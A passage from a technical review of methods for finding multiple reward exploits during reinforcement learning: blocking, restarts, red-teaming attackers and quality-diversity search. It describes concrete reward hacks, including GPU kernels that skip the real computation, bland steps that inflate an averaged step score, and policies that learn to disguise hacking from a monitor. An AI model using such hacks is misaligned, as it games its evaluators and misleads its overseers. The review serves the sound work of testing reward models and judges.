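A goal is too similar if it uses the same shot type as a recorded strategy and the shot comes from within 2 metres of the recorded position. The game's developers helped choose this rule. It stays fixed while each agent trains, so the agent doesn't have to adapt to a changing objective.

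Ten iterations of RAID found both strategies from the 20 ordinary runs and eight more. They took 14 hours, or about 84 minutes per agent, compared with 16 to 152 minutes for each ordinary run. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the development team, six of the strategies were exploits that human testers had already found. A person still has to decide whether each strategy is an exploit or good hockey.

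In a longer experiment of 30 iterations, the first ten agents all passed the 10% threshold, but only three of the last eleven did. In two experiments with different seeds, agents found strategies in different orders, and each experiment produced at least one strategy that the other didn't. A tester who wants a fuller list might therefore repeat the whole sequence with a new seed.

These results support blocking when many strategies work and the agent can reach them. A language model starts with strong tendencies from earlier training, so it may be much less able to reach alternative strategies. Blocking exploit A doesn't at first make the policy sample exploit B more often. Fuchs and colleagues note that RAID depends on how well the underlying algorithm explores once the old strategies stop earning rewards.

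### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Restarting from the beginning discards everything the policy has learned, and relearning it is slow when each step takes half an hour. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead restarted from partway through training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls, and a language-model judge scored its answers.

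Their method tracks moving averages of policy entropy, $\bar H$, and the judge's score, $\bar a$, over a window of $w$ updates. It detects a premature collapse at update $u$ when

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

hold for several checks in a row. Here $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are preset thresholds for a large fall in entropy and a negligible change in score. The condition on the score is there because entropy also falls when a policy becomes rightly confident.

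The method then restores the last checkpoint from before the collapse, along with the optimiser's state from that point, because the later running averages of past gradients would keep pushing the policy in the old direction. Training resumes with a stronger entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.005) and a learning rate a quarter lower. In the main run, Tang and colleagues resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed branch did better on validation questions than the original. This is weak evidence about exploits, because they changed two settings at once in a single run and were not studying reward hacking.

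In a run that exploits its judge, this trigger might come too late. The score keeps rising while an exploit spreads, and it levels off only once the exploit has taken over. By then, the last few checkpoints may have almost no alternatives left to restore. A stronger entropy bonus makes all unlikely tokens more likely, not just those a lost exploit needs.

The best checkpoint also depends on whether the tester blocks the leading exploit. In the running example, a checkpoint saved when A reaches half of all samples on the exact softmax path would produce about eight Bs per step of 256 samples, compared with just over one at the start. But A would be about 17 times as common as B, up from four times, so the run would probably return to A unless the tester blocked it. With A blocked, B would start out much more common than in a fresh run, although ordinary answers would also recover as A disappeared.

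### Blocking exploits while a language model trains

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) blocked exploits during training without restarting the policy. Their benchmark, SocioHack, simulates rule systems such as airline ticketing, drug patents and bankruptcy. The policy reads the rules and the ways to earn points, then writes a strategy. A second language model works out the consequences and the score. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the software adds a plain-language patch to the rules, and any later strategy that violates a patch earns nothing.

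Each standard run had ten iterations of six strategies. For comparison, Liu and colleagues prompted the untrained model repeatedly with the same kind of growing patch list and also drew all 60 strategies from it at once without patches. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found. The historical environments use real rules that regulators later amended, while the other two sets contain planted loopholes.

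| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Independent sampling without patches | 54% | 44% | 61% |

Without weight updates, patches gave no consistent advantage over plain sampling. Training with patches did best on the real rules, but plain sampling beat it on the fictional ones. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning without patches, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking known exploits.

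Liu and colleagues also varied the training settings in three of the historical environments. They were trying to suppress loophole discovery, so the settings that failed to do so are the useful ones for a tester. The standard run found 70% of the known loopholes. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 increased the share to 80%, and lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced it to 57%. Runs with entropy bonuses found between 63% and 73%. Resetting the trained weights every three steps gave 67%, so frequent restarts added nothing once blocking was in place. Each environment's score moved in steps of ten percentage points, so a three-point difference in the average may come from a single loophole.

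Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) combined blocking with restarts in *Active Attacks*, a paper on *red-teaming*, the search for prompts that make a model respond harmfully. An attacker model writes prompts, a victim model answers, and the attacker is rewarded according to a safety classifier's estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. At the end of each round, they fine-tuned the victim to refuse the prompts collected so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights and cleared its stored experience.

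Active Attacks was compared with three attackers trained against an unchanging victim, using the same number of reward queries. Each of those attackers' example prompts all fell into a single one of the classifier's 11 harm categories, while the examples from Active Attacks covered six. After a victim had learned to refuse prompts from the strongest of the three, 31% of the Active Attacks prompts still worked. Only 0.07% of that attacker's prompts worked on a victim that had learned to refuse the Active Attacks prompts. Fine-tuning the victim added about 6% to the training time, and diversity levelled off after five rounds.

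The evidence for one of the six categories is the question "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?", which seems harmless but which the classifier labelled as harmful specialised advice. Once the easy attacks had stopped working, the attacker may have started to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the victim's weaknesses, which would be a success for someone testing a judge.

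### Rewarding novelty and keeping an archive

A single run can also discourage repetition. Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones, usually measured by the distance between their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, an attacker trained this way produced prompts with fairly high embedding distances, but its example prompts were all requests to find vulnerabilities in a network. A prompt could count as novel just by changing the type of attack or the part of the network. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured diversity by harm category.

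*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are trained to sample prompts in proportion to a reward instead of concentrating on the best one. Yun and colleagues write the reward for red-teaming as the reference policy's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Sampling in proportion to this reward gives the same distribution as the optimum under a KL penalty, so a small $\beta$ concentrates it in the same way. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) acknowledges that the reward's temperature parameters are difficult to choose. It adds a second stage that restarts from the original model and trains it to imitate the successful prompts collected in the first. This can restore a better balance among prompts already found, but imitation alone provides no new ones. In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, the examples from a GFlowNet attacker were all about finding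 out where somebody lives.

*Quality-diversity search* divides the possible exploits into cells and keeps an archive of the best example found in each. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, applied one such method, MAP-Elites, to a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They edited correct solutions to make the final answer wrong and looked for edits that raised the score. Five kinds of edit at five sizes gave 25 cells. Each search could try 45 edits per solution.

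| Search method | Cells with at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| Search for the highest score only | 3 of 25 |
| MAP-Elites | 10 of 25 |
| Random edits, or trying every cell | 12 of 25 |

Searching only for the highest score missed most of the cells, as a single training run might. But the archive did no better than random edits, because 25 cells are few enough to try all of them. An archive would help more in a larger space, if someone could define useful cells for it.

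A search can visit most of the cells and still miss the worst flaw. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells where they knew every flaw's severity. They repaired each cell the search had visited. With 82% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining flaw was still 95% as severe as the worst original one. With 96% repaired, it was 62% as severe. Limiting how severe a missed flaw could be would require knowing how far any possible exploit could be from a tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance.

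### When two exploits count as the same

Blocking and archives both depend on a rule for deciding which exploits are similar, and RAID's simple rule missed some cases. One agent learned to shoot from two places, depending on where it started. RAID blocked a circle around the average position, but about a third of the agent's shots came from more than 2 metres away, so the next agent could still earn rewards for them. If an agent divided its shots equally between two places more than 4 metres apart, the circle could miss both. Fuchs and colleagues suggest clustering the shots first. They also found that agents could score without shooting, which their software initially failed to log because it recorded positions only for shots.

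Text has no obvious threshold equivalent to 2 metres. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tried different thresholds for adding a test to its archive, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chose 0.2 because it gave more failures and more diversity. This is a reasonable way to tune a search, but it doesn't establish that two failures on opposite sides of the threshold have different causes.

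A more useful rule for a tester is that two exploits are the same if one repair stops both. The ten cells that MAP-Elites filled look quite different by this standard. The reward model's overall score was the average of its step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps averaging $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps that average $\bar u$ changes the overall score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Because the total score is the average of the step scores, adding four bland steps that score 0.95 to a four-step solution averaging 0.70 raises the total by 0.125, whatever the steps contain. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead, the number of successful edits fell from 44 to one, so most of the ten cells contained versions of the same flaw. The change worked less well on harder problems, where 19 edits still succeeded, though with much smaller gains.

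The answer can also depend on which repair the tester is considering. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack in a task where the model must write its own GPU routine, or *kernel*. In one, the code defines a kernel but never calls it. In another, it calls a kernel that returns its input unchanged. Both avoid the real computation, so a reliable test for skipped computation would stop both, while a simpler check for unused code would catch only the first.

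Differences in wording also make counts of exploits unreliable. Liu and colleagues continued five of their SocioHack runs for 100 iterations and counted between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. But the patches often addressed the wording rather than the mechanism, so many later strategies reused an old mechanism in language that complied with the patches. When two people judged whether a strategy used the loophole that a given amendment closes, they agreed on 83 of 100 strategy-amendment pairs. One strategy can also combine several loopholes. An airline strategy matched nine of the ten known amendments, so blocking that exact combination would leave most of its parts available.

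### Training on a changed reward

Blocking changes the reward, so a tester must check that the new exploits also work on the original judge. This is simple if the block only takes reward away, because any response that scores high in the blocked run would score at least as high with the original judge. If the tester has instead retrained the judge or the victim, as Yun and colleagues did, the retraining may have created new weaknesses, so the tester must try each exploit on the original model.

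Ordinary training may not reach an exploit found by blocking another, even if the exploit is confirmed. Blocking the leading exploit gives others time and samples they would not otherwise have had. In the masked runs by Lyu and colleagues, for example, a lower-ranked exploit took over. Such a result is evidence of a flaw in the judge, but it can't be used to predict what an unblocked run will do.

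The blocking mechanism also becomes part of the scorer, so the policy can learn to fool it. *CUDA-L1* (2025), another project on GPU code, keeps a database of known hacks. When a program's reward jumps, a checking model examines the program alongside the three most similar cases. A variant of a known hack that raises the reward only modestly might never trigger that check. Deng and colleagues warn more generally that putting a hack monitor into the reward may teach a model to disguise its hacking. A tester could then mistake a better disguise for a new flaw in the judge.

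A blocked run that finds no new exploit is also hard to interpret. In the running example, B's expected onset is around step 240 even with A blocked, so a run that stopped at step 200 would probably miss B and make the judge look as if it had no other flaw.
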